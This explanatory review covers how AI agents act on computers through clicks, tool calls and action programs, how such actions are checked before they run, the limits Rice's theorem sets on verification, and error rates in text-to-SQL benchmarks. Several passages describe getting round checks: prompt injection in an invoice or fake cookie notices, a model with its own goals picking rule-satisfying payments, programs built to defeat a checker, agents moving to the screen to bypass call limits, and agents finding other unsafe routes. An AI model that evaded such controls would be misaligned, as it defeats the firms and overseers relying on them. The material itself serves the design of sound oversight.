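# Agent actions as checkable programs and as clicks and keystrokes

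## Two ways an agent can act on a computer

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that turns the model's output into actions, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. It can act on a computer in two broad ways. A screen agent uses the same graphical interface as people do, reading the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling. Other agents write text for software to execute, which can be a tool call or an action program. A tool call invokes a named operation with arguments of specified types, such as pay(payee, amount). An action program is a piece of code that often combines several tool calls with conditions and loops.

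Whether an agent acts through written calls or through clicks affects how it can be overseen. A written payment order names the payee and the sum before any money moves, so a person can read it and software can compare the sum with a limit. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the literature up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) call typed operations (calls with defined argument types) the most legible interface an agent can have, because the service receiving the call can identify the caller, check the arguments and keep a record. They also note that a call with valid arguments can still be the wrong call. How much checking written calls allow, and how much of that checking also works for clicks, depends on how agents run.

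### The agent loop

Both kinds of agent run in the same cycle of observing, choosing an action and seeing the result. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, set it out formally after reviewing 87 agents. At time t the computer is in a state sₜ, which includes every running process. The agent receives only an observation oₜ, for example a screenshot of the window in front. From that observation and the user's instruction i, the model draws an action from a probability distribution π, its policy:

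aₜ ~ π(· | oₜ, i)

The action changes the computer's state, the agent receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent has carried out the instruction or reaches a step limit. Most working agents also keep a memory of earlier steps. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 300 test tasks on the Salesforce business platform, therefore makes the next action depend on all observations and actions so far.

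In this notation, the agent acts on a partial view of the machine, so an action that looks sensible can be based on wrong assumptions about the machine's state. The model also samples its actions, so the same request can lead to different actions on another run, and checking one run does not establish what the next will contain.

The model does not operate the computer directly. According to the *Computer use tool* documentation from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the model returns a request, the developer's application performs it, and the application sends back a screenshot or a short acknowledgement. OpenAI describes the same arrangement for shell commands (text commands that an operating system accepts), where the model proposes a command and separate software runs it. Every action, whether a click or a program, therefore exists as text before any software carries it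 out.

### A range of forms

Sager and colleagues sort actions into four types: mouse, touch and keyboard events; direct access to interface elements; operations tailored to a task; and executable code. Shell commands are executable code, but they are worth discussing separately because one line can do so much.

The lowest-level form of action is an event at a point on the screen. In Anthropic's tool, a click is an operation named left_click with a pair of coordinates, such as [512, 742], measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. Sixteen other operations cover actions such as typing, scrolling and dragging.

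An agent can also click an element by naming it instead of giving its screen coordinates. Many applications publish an accessibility tree, a structured list of their buttons, fields and links, mainly for screen readers and other assistive software. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, an agent can request this list, find a button called "Search" with the tag ref_4, and click ref_4. The reference still works if the page layout shifts. The agent still needs coordinates for drawings, remote desktops and other content that the tree leaves out, and the tool's click operation accepts either a reference or coordinates.

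A tailored tool call, such as send_email or create_event, typically replaces a series of clicks, but somebody has to build each operation. Shell commands need less preparation, and a single line can move a file, delete a folder or start another program. Sager and colleagues divide whole programs into straight-line code, which is a plain sequence of steps, and code with its own conditions, loops and functions. They also separate code that calls general functions, such as "click this element", from code that calls functions built for the task.

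As that last distinction shows, the two ways of acting can overlap. OpenAI's developer guide to computer use describes two ways for a model to operate an interface. The model can return structured mouse and keyboard actions, or it can write a script using PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard, or Playwright, which drives a web browser. OpenAI recommends scripts for its GPT-6 Astra model. Such a script can contain loops and conditions and still act through clicks. *HybridCUA* (2026), a research agent, uses the same operation for shell commands and PyAutoGUI clicks, and that operation runs whatever command it receives.

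A program can consist of clicks, and a tool call can also be carried out through clicks. For example, a vendor can add a function such as GenerateReport(startDate, endDate) to an old accounting program, and the function then operates the program's menus out of sight. Actions fall along a range according to how much of their intended effect appears in their text. A shell command that deletes a folder names the folder, while a hundred lines of Python full of screen coordinates may name nothing that a reader would recognise.

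The accounting example comes from *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, a comparison by Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of operations that one piece of software offers to others, and a GUI is a graphical user interface. The paper opens with the task of creating a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An API agent with the right access can do this in one call, while a screen agent opens the site, finds the day, fills in the fields and presses the buttons. The gap is wider for longer office tasks. Setting up a sales territory in Salesforce, an example from Dai and colleagues, takes a person 31 steps across eight pages.

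Zhang and colleagues compare API agents and screen agents on nine dimensions. They favour APIs on speed, reliability, upkeep and security. APIs are more secure because an operator can set separate access rules and rate limits for each operation. Screen agents have wider reach because they can work with nearly any program that has a window, whereas developers, especially of mobile apps, often expose only part of their software's functions through APIs.

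The paper rates API agents as often opaque, because their calls happen in the background and the user may see only the outcome. It rates screen agents as easy to follow, click by click. These ratings are awkward for anyone who prefers programs on grounds of oversight, but they concern how easily a user can watch an agent act. A tool call is easy to inspect beforehand, but only if somebody has arranged to hold it back and display it. The paper's comparison rests on argument and earlier literature, with no experiment of its own. Its judgements of reliability date from March 2025, so they are the part most likely to be out of date.

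### One invoice, three forms

Suppose a supplier, Northgate Paper, emails a small firm an invoice for 480 euros, and the firm asks its agent to pay it. The firm's rules allow the agent to spend at most 500 euros per payment and 1,000 euros per day. Northgate Paper is already on the bank's list of saved payees.

A screen agent might produce the actions on the left. The notes on the right are for the reader and are not part of the agent's output.

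```
click (214, 338)           open the email
click (655, 590)           open the attached invoice
screenshot                 read the payee and the amount
click (96, 22)             switch to the bank's website
click (140, 310)           "New payment"
click (520, 260)           payee field
type "Northgate Paper"
click (520, 330)           amount field
type "480.00"
click (610, 540)           "Continue"
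click (610, 540)           "Confirm"
```

An agent with access to a payment operation can do the last eight of these steps in one tool call:

```
pay(payee="Northgate Paper", amount=480.00)
```

And an agent that writes programs might produce this:

```
invoice = read_invoice(email)
if invoice.amount <= 500 and paid_today() + invoice.amount <= 1000:
    pay(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
else:
    ask_user(invoice)
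```

Each form leaves something out. In the list of clicks, the action that moves the money is identical to the one before it, which makes a click harder to check. The tool call gives the payee and the sum but not where they came from, and the model may have misread the invoice. The program shows where the figures come from and under what conditions it will pay, but it doesn't contain the number 480. Someone who approves the program therefore approves a rule for making payments, with the amount still to come from the email, rather than the one payment specified in the tool call.

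The agent wrote the condition in the program's second line and might leave it out on another run, so the firm's limits must be enforced by software that the agent does not write. That software must also keep a record of earlier payments. If three invoices of 480 euros arrive on one day, each is under 500 and the first two total 960, but the third would bring the total to 1,440 and break the daily limit. Zhu and Cai describe the general problem of permitted calls adding up to a forbidden result. They argue for separating three steps: the model proposes an action, the surrounding software decides whether policy allows it, and the service, here the bank, gives final authorisation.

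### Checking before the action runs

In a pre-execution check, a person or software decides whether to allow an action before it has any effect. In the invoice example, the check could come before the last click, before the payment call reaches the bank, or before the program starts. Software can also pause a running program at each tool call and decide whether to allow that call.

Training, by contrast, changes which actions a model is likely to propose, but does not decide whether a particular proposed action is allowed. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds, but in the help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, it warns users of its desktop agent not to treat this training as a substitute for blocking access to sensitive applications.

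Monitoring happens while the agent runs. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, scan screenshots and page text for signs of manipulation and prompt the model to verify where an instruction came from, which leaves the decision with the model. A person watching the screen can also stop the agent, but only before it clicks "Confirm". An audit happens afterward. The firm can compare the day's payments with the day's invoices to find an error and tighten its rules, but it has to ask for its money back.

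A check has to come at the right point and at the right level of detail. Models now often return several actions in one response, so the last four lines of the click list could arrive together. Because one response can complete a whole operation, Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each action runs. OpenAI asks developers to keep users in control of purchases, destructive changes and sending data, and it counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it. A check can also lack detail. Anthropic's desktop agent asks the user's permission before it first uses each application, which controls access, but allowing it to use a browser sets no limit on what it may spend there.

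Some checks concern only whether an action will land where the model aimed it. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that makes two such checks immediately before input. For an action on a labelled element, the system confirms that the element is still the same one and can still accept the action. For a click at coordinates, it compares the current arrangement of windows with the last screenshot. If something has changed, the system sends no input and tells the model to look again. This would stop a click meant for "Cancel" from hitting a dialog box that has just opened over it, but it would not stop the model from correctly clicking "Confirm" on a 5,000-euro transaction that the user didn't want.

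### What a check is meant to catch

The first danger is an honest mistake. The agent misses a decimal point and enters 48,000 euros, or it overlooks its own earlier payment and pays twice. The 500-euro limit blocks the first error but not the second. The daily limit does not block the second either, because two payments of 480 euros total 960.

Prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction. For example, an invoice could contain a line telling the agent to use a different bank account. Anthropic acknowledges in its developer documentation that Claude sometimes follows instructions on a page even when they conflict with the user's. A check on payment amounts would not catch the altered invoice if the amount was correct and only the payee was wrong. A list of approved accounts would work better, provided the agent cannot add to it.

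The third possibility is a model that pursues goals other than the user's. Accidental errors aren't chosen to get around the rules, and an attacker who injects text may have to guess what the rules are. A model with other goals may see the rules and can then choose actions that satisfy all of them, such as two payments of 480 euros to an approved supplier that delivered nothing. Checks still limit what such a model can do, but how much depends on whether the rules cover everything the firm cares about. A record of few accidents is weak evidence that they do.

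### How agents combine the two

Most agents in use in late 2026 do both. Anthropic announced in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (March 2026) that Claude would use the most precise tool first. Its desktop agent starts with connectors (ready-made tool calls for services such as Gmail or Slack), then tries the browser, then the screen. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works with files and commands. OpenAI's *Computer Use* guide for Codex reserves the screen for tasks that depend on a graphical interface and are hard to verify through files or command output alone.

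Research systems put both kinds of action in one list. The agent in *CUA-Master* (2026) can click, scroll, run a shell command or make a tool call at any step, whichever suits the current state of the machine. Wang and colleagues also let the model choose, and found that different models divided the work differently among the same options.

Agents that can run code still use the graphical interface. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that can do both, GPT-6 Astra scored highest of four models. It used 49.5% of its recorded calls to look at the graphical interface and 23.4% to operate it, leaving about 27% for reading and writing files, running code, planning and other tasks. These figures understate its use of code, because a shell call that bundles several operations counts as one call.

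Combining the two forms creates a problem for anyone writing rules that neither form has alone, because an agent can use the screen to get around limits on its calls. Zhu and Cai recommend structured calls wherever they are adequate and the screen where they are not, with the same policy applied to both. Otherwise, if the firm's software refuses a call to pay 600 euros, the agent could still make the payment by opening the bank's website and typing 600 into the form.

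## What makes an action checkable before it runs

An action is checkable for a given property if a procedure can decide, from the action's text and the facts known beforehand, whether the property will hold when the action runs. The procedure has to finish, and its answer has to be right. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) puts this compactly for tool calls. It defines a gate as a function

g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}

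The gate reads the proposed call and the current contents of a database and returns a verdict. It doesn't call a language model or write anything.

The gate can enforce a limit of 500 euros on pay("Plumber Ltd", 480) by comparing 480 with 500. To enforce a daily limit, it also needs the record of earlier payments, which the firm has before the call runs. The gate has nothing to compare for click(412, 300), because the click's effect depends on what the screen shows at that instant. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site.

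Whether an action can be checked before it runs depends on the property being checked and the facts available. Software can decide whether click(412, 300) falls inside a window, but it cannot tell from a call that pays a plumber whether the plumber did the work. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, separate two reasons why a check can fail. The checker may lack information, for example because the program will read input that does not exist yet, or it may have all the information and still lack the computational power to reach an answer. Better access to the screen or a database helps with missing information but not with a question that no procedure can answer.

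### Four properties that are easy to confuse

An action has fixed syntax if software can parse it into an operation and its arguments. It has fixed meaning if the same text always has the same effect, described in the terms that the rules use. A property of the action is decidable if some procedure can always correctly determine whether the action has it. The action is readable if a person can tell what it will do. An action can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others, though arguments for action programs often fail to distinguish them.

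The syntax of click(412, 300) is fixed, consisting of a name and two whole numbers. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) compares typed actions with high-level programming languages and clicks with assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. If anything, clicks are harder to check than assembly code, because a processor's manual defines what each instruction does, whereas no manual lists what a click at a given point does on every web page.

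Tool calls can have the same weakness. An adapter, a layer of software between the model and the tool, may fill in default values, rewrite arguments and replace placeholders before the call reaches the code that executes it. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) found errors in which a parameter's meaning changed inside the adapter. A checker that reads the call before these changes is checking a different call from the one that runs.

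A property can be undecidable even when a program's meaning is fixed and its code is readable. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long and any programmer can follow it. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unsettled when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test run.

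Software can also check text that people would struggle to read. For example, a program can quickly add up the amounts in a file of 100,000 payment orders and compare the total with a limit.

### Four hard cases

| Action | Fixed syntax | Fixed meaning | What software can decide beforehand | Readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command that downloads and runs a script | Yes | No, the server supplies the script | Whether the address is on an approved list | Yes, but the script is out of sight |
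| send_email with a free-text body | Yes | Yes, it sends this text to this address | Who receives it, but not reliably whether the text is harmless | Yes |
| Program that branches on data not yet read | Yes | Yes, as a rule for acting | Often, limits that hold on every branch, but not which branch will run | If it is short |
| Click on a reliably labelled button | Yes | Yes, while the label stays accurate | Which button it will press, in which application | Yes |

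The checker lacks the information to judge the download command because the command's text gives only the script's address, and whoever controls the server can change the script after the check. Software could download the script first, keep that exact copy and show it to the checker, which would then have complete information but would have to judge an arbitrary program. Ordinary shell commands can also leave out information the checker needs, though the problem is milder. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, attributes this to the shell's reliance on outside programs and outside state, and to expansion, the step in which the shell replaces variables and wildcards with their current values. For example, a command to delete everything under a folder named in a variable can delete far more if the variable is empty.

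Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers an assistant that can call send_email(to, body) and transfer(to, amount) under three policies: it must not email personal data to unapproved recipients, transfer more than a set sum to anyone in a day, or send anything after the user revokes its access. Software can check the daily sum and the revocation exactly, but deciding whether an email's body contains personal data requires a judge, usually another model, that sometimes errs.

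Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, to such judges. Each rate of missed violations has a lowest attainable rate of wrongly blocked emails, which no combination of judges working from the same information can beat. A stricter threshold misses fewer violations but wrongly blocks more emails. The firm could instead change the rule. Software can match a list of banned phrases exactly, and it can just as easily enforce a rule that allows only approved template texts, but an assistant that can send only templates is much less useful.

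The invoice program from the previous section pays or asks the user depending on what an email contains, so nobody knows which it will do before it opens the email. A checker can still establish that, for any invoice, every path to the payment passes through the test for 500 euros, but it cannot establish who will get the money.

Screen agents can work in the same way. In the system that Foerster and colleagues built, a planning model writes a complete branching plan before it receives anything from the screen. A separate model then reads the screen, and its answers determine which branches run. These plans average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches when the same kind of system plans tasks with typed tools. Text on a web page cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still influence which steps run. For example, a fake button may cause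 the screen-reading model to give a wrong answer, which sends the agent down a branch that suits an attacker. Inspecting the plan therefore shows every operation that could run, but not the sequence that will run.

A label can identify what a click acts on, which the coordinates alone don't show. If the accessibility tree identifies an element as the "Delete account" button of a known application, a rule against deleting accounts can block the click. This check depends on the label being accurate, and on many pages outsiders write some of the labels. Foerster and colleagues placed fake cookie notices inside advertisements, and the page's own structure described them as cookie notices. An accurate label can also be insufficient. A "Confirm" label on a bank's website doesn't include the sum, so the checker would also have to read the amount field, using methods described in the section on checking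 clicks and keystrokes.

An action written in a formal language is not necessarily checkable, as the download command shows. A labelled click in a bank's own application can be easier to check than a line of shell code.

### Rice's theorem

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that precisely describes the second kind of failure, in which the checker has all the information and still cannot answer. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves that way. This holds in any language that can express every computation, including Python and the shell. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "pay", which is easy to check. It does cover whether the program never pays more than 500 euros, because that depends on what the program does. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026)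 gives a similar example, an agent that stays within its refund limit.

The proof builds on an earlier result. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose somebody had a checker that could decide, for every program, whether it will ever pay more than 500 euros. Take any program q and build a new one from it:

```
run q with its payments switched off
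pay("Plumber Ltd", 600)
```

The new program pays 600 euros if q stops and never reaches the payment if q runs forever, so the checker's verdict on these two lines would reveal whether q stops. Since q could be any program, the checker would do what Turing proved impossible, so no such checker exists.

The same construction works for other properties of behaviour. A program that does nothing visible either has the property or lacks it. If we replace the payment with behaviour that gets the opposite verdict, the checker again has to find out whether q stops. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a version that covers properties of the sequence of actions a program performs. Rice's original theorem concerns the result a program returns, which fits agents poorly because a program can empty an account without ever returning a result.

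The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but still allows one that is right about the invoice program. It also does not establish how often mistakes occur. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test run of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Test runs of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

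Pérez-Acle then tried programs built to defeat a particular checker. Each one runs the checker on its own code, then performs the forbidden operation if the checker returns "safe" and does nothing if it returns "unsafe". Of eight checkers, only the one that simulated the program for its whole allotted time was right. Rice's theorem may therefore matter little for an agent's honest mistakes, but it matters more if a model has goals of its own and can write code with the checker in mind.

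Real computers have limited memory and real programs run under time limits, so in principle a checker can answer any question about a program by simulating it until the time runs out. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, on some programs, take about as long as the time limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar result for whole agents. With bounds on the agent's context, stored values and running time, predicting whether it will run a dangerous program is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems.

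Franco and Gershenson count a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like some dangerous program, even one nobody knows of yet, so a filter has to recognise the behaviour however it is disguised in the code. The claim in their title is therefore broader than a firm with a spending limit needs to worry about, since the firm can refuse transfers above 500 euros by checking only the amount of the next transfer.

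### Ways round the theorem

One way to make actions checkable is to restrict the language they are written in. If the language rules out open-ended loops, so that a program's text sets a limit on its running time, a checker can determine what the program does on a given input by simulating it. A single tool call is the most restricted case. Amer and colleagues warn that restricting the format of programs does not help unless it also restricts what they can compute. For example, wrapping every action in a typed call does not make the actions checkable if one of the arguments can be an arbitrary script.

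Another approach is to keep a richer language and refuse some safe programs. Linux does this for eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the operating system's core. A verifier admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. How many safe programs it rejects depends on how precise its analysis is. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude rule that refuses any program containing the forbidden operation, even in a part that never runs. On a set of tiny abstract machines, the rule admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three internal states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Type checking, which rejects code that combines values in disallowed ways, also refuses some safe programs but is far more refined.

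The third is to make the agent supply a proof that its program is safe. Searching for a proof may go on forever, but checking a written one is mechanical and always ends. The agent therefore does the hard work instead of the checker. A program without a proof does not run, even if it is safe, and nobody can yet supply a proof for the Goldbach program.

A firm can also check each call when the program reaches it, instead of checking the whole program in advance. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees every action and can stop each one can exactly enforce a ban on any named set of actions. Reading the program beforehand cannot do that for every program. For example, whether a program will stay within the refund limit in *Intent-Driven Computing* is undecidable in general, but a monitor can check the limit at each refund with a simple sum.

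Checking call by call has its own drawbacks. The monitor may stop a program partway through, for example after it has paid a supplier but before it has recorded the payment. The monitor also cannot enforce some rules. Ray's example is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". When the program tries to make a payment, the monitor cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow. Blocking the payment would also stop programs that would have complied, but the monitor cannot reverse a payment it has allowed.

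### The argument for action programs

The case for having agents write programs, so that people or software can check what they do, rests on six premises:

1. The action has a meaning fixed beforehand.
2. That meaning matches the request.
3. A checker can decide whether the action breaks the rules.
4. The rules and the descriptions of the tools are right.
5. Nothing acts outside the checked route.
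6. Agents limited in this way can still do the work.

The firm can stop every forbidden action if each action's meaning is fixed, the checker can decide whether it is allowed, the rules are right and there is no route around the check. If the actions also match the request, the permitted ones do what the user wanted. The sixth premise makes the arrangement worth having. A screen agent under the same kind of check needs all six premises too. The clearest advantage of written calls is their fixed meaning, but long programs can be harder to decide on than single clicks.

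If an action's meaning is not fixed, the checker can approve one action and the computer can perform another. This is a common fault in existing software. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* found that 33% of the applications it studied did not check that the target was ready, so shell commands, clicks or typing went to missing resources or to the wrong part of the interface. One agent sent commands to a terminal window before opening it.

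An action can satisfy every rule and still not be what the user asked for. For example, an agent might pay Plumber Ltd 480 euros, within all limits, when the user meant the electrician. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and identified translation from ordinary language as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. These figures are a weak guide to how often an agent would pay the wrong tradesman, because writing PDDL is a much more specialised task than filling in a payment call. The reviewers also give most of their main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

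If the checker cannot always decide whether an action is safe, its designer must choose whether it will refuse some safe actions, let some unsafe ones through, or sometimes keep the user waiting indefinitely.

A system that applies its rules consistently will still make wrong decisions if the rules are wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system that checks tool use against logical rules, warns that a faulty rule, a missing exception or an incomplete tool description can each produce an incorrect verdict. Suppose the description of the pay tool gives amounts in euros, but the bank's service reads them in pounds. The check would approve a payment of 480 as within the 500-euro limit, even though it costs the firm more than 500 euros. Zhu and Cai mention another problem, which is that some operations take effect again each time they run. An agent that retries a payment after a lost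 connection may therefore pay twice.

Software can help authors find some mistakes in their rules. Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no procedure can decide for every rule set whether it is trivial (roughly, whether it fails to separate allowed actions from forbidden ones). Rules for spending caps and revoked access need only counters that go up, and software can analyse rule sets of that kind.

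An agent can bypass a check if it has another route to the outside world. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) presents a theorem that, given a finite list of typed actions and a deterministic check outside the model, nothing the model writes can cause an action that the check denies. The theorem assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action goes through the check. This is often the hardest part to achieve in practice. The theorem also covers only authorisation, so a model can still misuse the actions it has permission to take.

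The checking software can itself leave gaps. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a gate that crashes lets the call through, so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. A firm would probably want the opposite default for payments, since otherwise any input that crashes the gate gets past it.

Finally, limits that stop agents from doing their work give people a reason to loosen them. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions, where checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Foerster and colleagues report a less discouraging result. Their screen agents, which used plans written in advance, kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of desktop tasks.

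Open-ended loops and arbitrary scripts let an agent do more, but they also prevent a checker from verifying its behaviour in advance. A firm whose agent only pays invoices loses little by giving them up, but a firm that wants its agent to write and test software can't do without them.

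## Turning a request into a program: the evidence from semantic parsing

The argument for action programs depends on a program's meaning matching the user's request. The best evidence on how often it does comes from semantic parsing, the translation of a sentence into a formal expression that a machine can execute. Researchers have worked on semantic parsing since the 1970s, often with database queries, and they have large collections of questions paired with handwritten queries.

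### From a question to a query

Eyal, Bachar and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing*, give a short example: "What type of pet is the youngest animal, and how much does it weigh?" In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, this becomes:

```
SELECT PetType, Weight
FROM Pets
ORDER BY Pet_Age LIMIT 1
```

The query sorts the table of pets by age from lowest to highest, keeps the first row and returns the animal's type and weight. To write it, the translator had to work out that "youngest" means the lowest value in the Pet_Age column. Keeping only one row assumes that no two pets share the lowest age. If two do, the query drops one of them without warning.

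*Toward Code Generation* (Lee, Gottschlich and Roth, 2021) traces how semantic parsing methods changed. Early systems matched sentences against patterns that programmers wrote by hand, so they worked in one subject area and failed on unfamiliar wording. From the 1990s, systems learned their rules from examples of sentences paired with queries. Neural networks later removed most of the remaining manual work, although they were worse than the older grammars at combining simple parts into complex meanings.

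Most of these systems only retrieved information. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (Andreas, Bufe and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to small programs that also take actions. Its dataset, SMCalFlow, contains 41,517 conversations about calendars, weather, places and people, with a program for each thing the user says. When a user wants a reminder to go to the airport at 8 a.m., the program builds a calendar event and shows it to them, and the system saves the event only after they confirm.

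Their best model reproduced the annotator's program exactly in 66.5% of test turns. This figure understates its accuracy, since 15 of the 100 mismatches they examined were acceptable alternatives. Large language models have since replaced such models, and they can write queries for databases they were not trained on.

### Ruling out malformed queries

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nothing in that process guarantees valid SQL. Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau (2021), in *PICARD*, removed most invalid queries with grammar-constrained decoding, which checks each token before it becomes part of the query. It works in four steps:

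1. The model scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next.
2. PICARD keeps the few tokens with the highest scores, for example the top two, and discards the rest.
3. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of code, tries to extend the unfinished query with each remaining token. If a token breaks a rule, PICARD sets its score to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it.
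4. The system keeps several of the best unfinished queries, so that one dead end doesn't stop the search, and repeats the process until a query is complete.

PICARD can apply three levels of checking. The lowest checks only individual words. For a question about phone numbers, the model wrote the column name cell_phone, but the database has only cell_number, so PICARD rejected it. The middle level also checks structure, such as the order of clauses.

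The highest level checks whether the columns belong to the tables in the query. For the question "What are the makers and models?", the model selected the columns maker and model from a table called car_makers. Both columns exist in the database, but only the table model_list contains both. SQL puts the column names before the table name, so PICARD has to store the column names and check them against the table once the model generates its name.

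On the Spider benchmark, a standard set of test questions covering more than 200 databases, PICARD reduced the share of the largest model's queries that failed to run from 12% to 2%. The share that returned the right result rose less, from 74.4% to 79.3%, so the share that ran but returned a wrong result increased from about 14% to about 19%. Only about half of the queries that PICARD kept from failing gave the right result, because when PICARD blocks an invalid token, the model continues with a different one, which can be valid and still wrong.

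Saxer, Aigner and colleagues (2025), in *Query Carefully*, saw the same effect with another method. They sent each database error message back to the model and let it try again up to three times. This eliminated the errors but increased the number of wrong results. That can be worse for users, who get a warning from an error message but not from a wrong result.

The documentation for ServiceNow's *PICARD* code distinguishes valid queries, which run without an error, from semantically correct ones, which reflect the meaning of the question. Grammar rules can guarantee only validity. For an agent's tool calls, they would guarantee a real operation name and arguments of the right type, but not that the call makes the payment the user asked for.

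### A query that passes every check and is wrong

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, give an example from a benchmark for Snowflake, a commercial database. The question requests daily weather for July 2019 within 5 kilometres of latitude 26.75, longitude 51.5, which is a point in the Persian Gulf. The query contains this expression:

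```
ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)
```

The numbers are in the same order as in the question, but Snowflake's ST_POINT function takes the longitude first, so the query looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine.

The expression is grammatical, and both arguments are numbers, as the function requires. A range check would not catch the swap, because 51.5 is a possible latitude and 26.75 a possible longitude. The database runs the query and returns whatever weather it holds for the wrong place. A stricter type system could treat latitudes and longitudes as different types and reject the query, but only if each number in the query had the correct label.

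A human annotator wrote this query, and the benchmark used it as the correct answer, so a system that put the coordinates in the right order would have been scored as wrong.

### The audit of two benchmarks

Jin and Zhu's audit, published in January 2026, covers two benchmarks for text-to-SQL systems, which translate questions into SQL. They examined 498 examples from BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD, a benchmark that spans 37 subject areas. They also examined the 121 examples with published answers in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider.

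The audit began with an AI reviewer, built on OpenAI's o3 model, that ran test queries on each example's database and reported any fault it found. Four human SQL experts then checked every flagged example. Two of them judged each case independently, and all four discussed it if the two disagreed. Finally, the experts searched for similar mistakes in other examples from the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty examples from an earlier audit.

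They found errors in 263 of the 498 BIRD examples (52.8%) and in 76 of the 121 Spider examples (62.8%). They sorted the errors into four kinds, and an example can have more than one kind.

| Kind of error | Share of faulty BIRD examples | Share of faulty Spider examples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not follow the logic of the question | 29% | 49% | The question excludes the boundary values, but the query includes them |
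| The query misreads the data or how the database organises it | 58% | 58% | A query about schools also counts school districts |
| The annotator's knowledge of the subject is wrong | 11% | 12% | A Formula 1 driver who finishes a lap behind counts as not finishing |
| The question is ambiguous | 30% | 24% | "Doctor's diagnosis" could refer to either of two columns |

These rates depend on what counts as an error. Seven of the Spider examples are on the list because the expected answer omits quotation marks and the question doesn't mention this, an omission that would rarely matter to a real user. Jin and Zhu corrected 48 of 100 questions sampled at random from BIRD's full development set. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) found errors in 34% of 200 questions drawn at random from the same set. Earlier audits of BIRD and Spider gave rates from 7% to just over 50%. The exact rate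 is therefore uncertain, but two separate teams that checked random samples of BIRD found errors in a third or more of the questions.

Jin and Zhu then tested 16 text-to-SQL systems on their 100 questions, before and after correction. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. On 12 of the questions it gained, only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of those CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one. *MCI-SQL* (2026) also found that systems scored clearly higher on corrected BIRD questions than on the originals. Not every system gained, and one in Jin and Zhu's test fell from second place to eleventh.

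### Unreliable scores and fallible experts

Benchmark scores can also be too high. Zhou and colleagues estimate that 37% of BIRD's reference queries are wrong. If so, a system that always answered correctly should score not much above 63%, but the reported scores of leading systems exceed 80%. Unless the questions behind those scores have far fewer errors, these systems probably get some of their points by making the same mistakes as the annotators.

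Models can learn such mistakes from training data. A model trained on uncorrected examples removed duplicates properly in only 5 of the 30 problems that required it (Zhu and Choi, 2026, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*).

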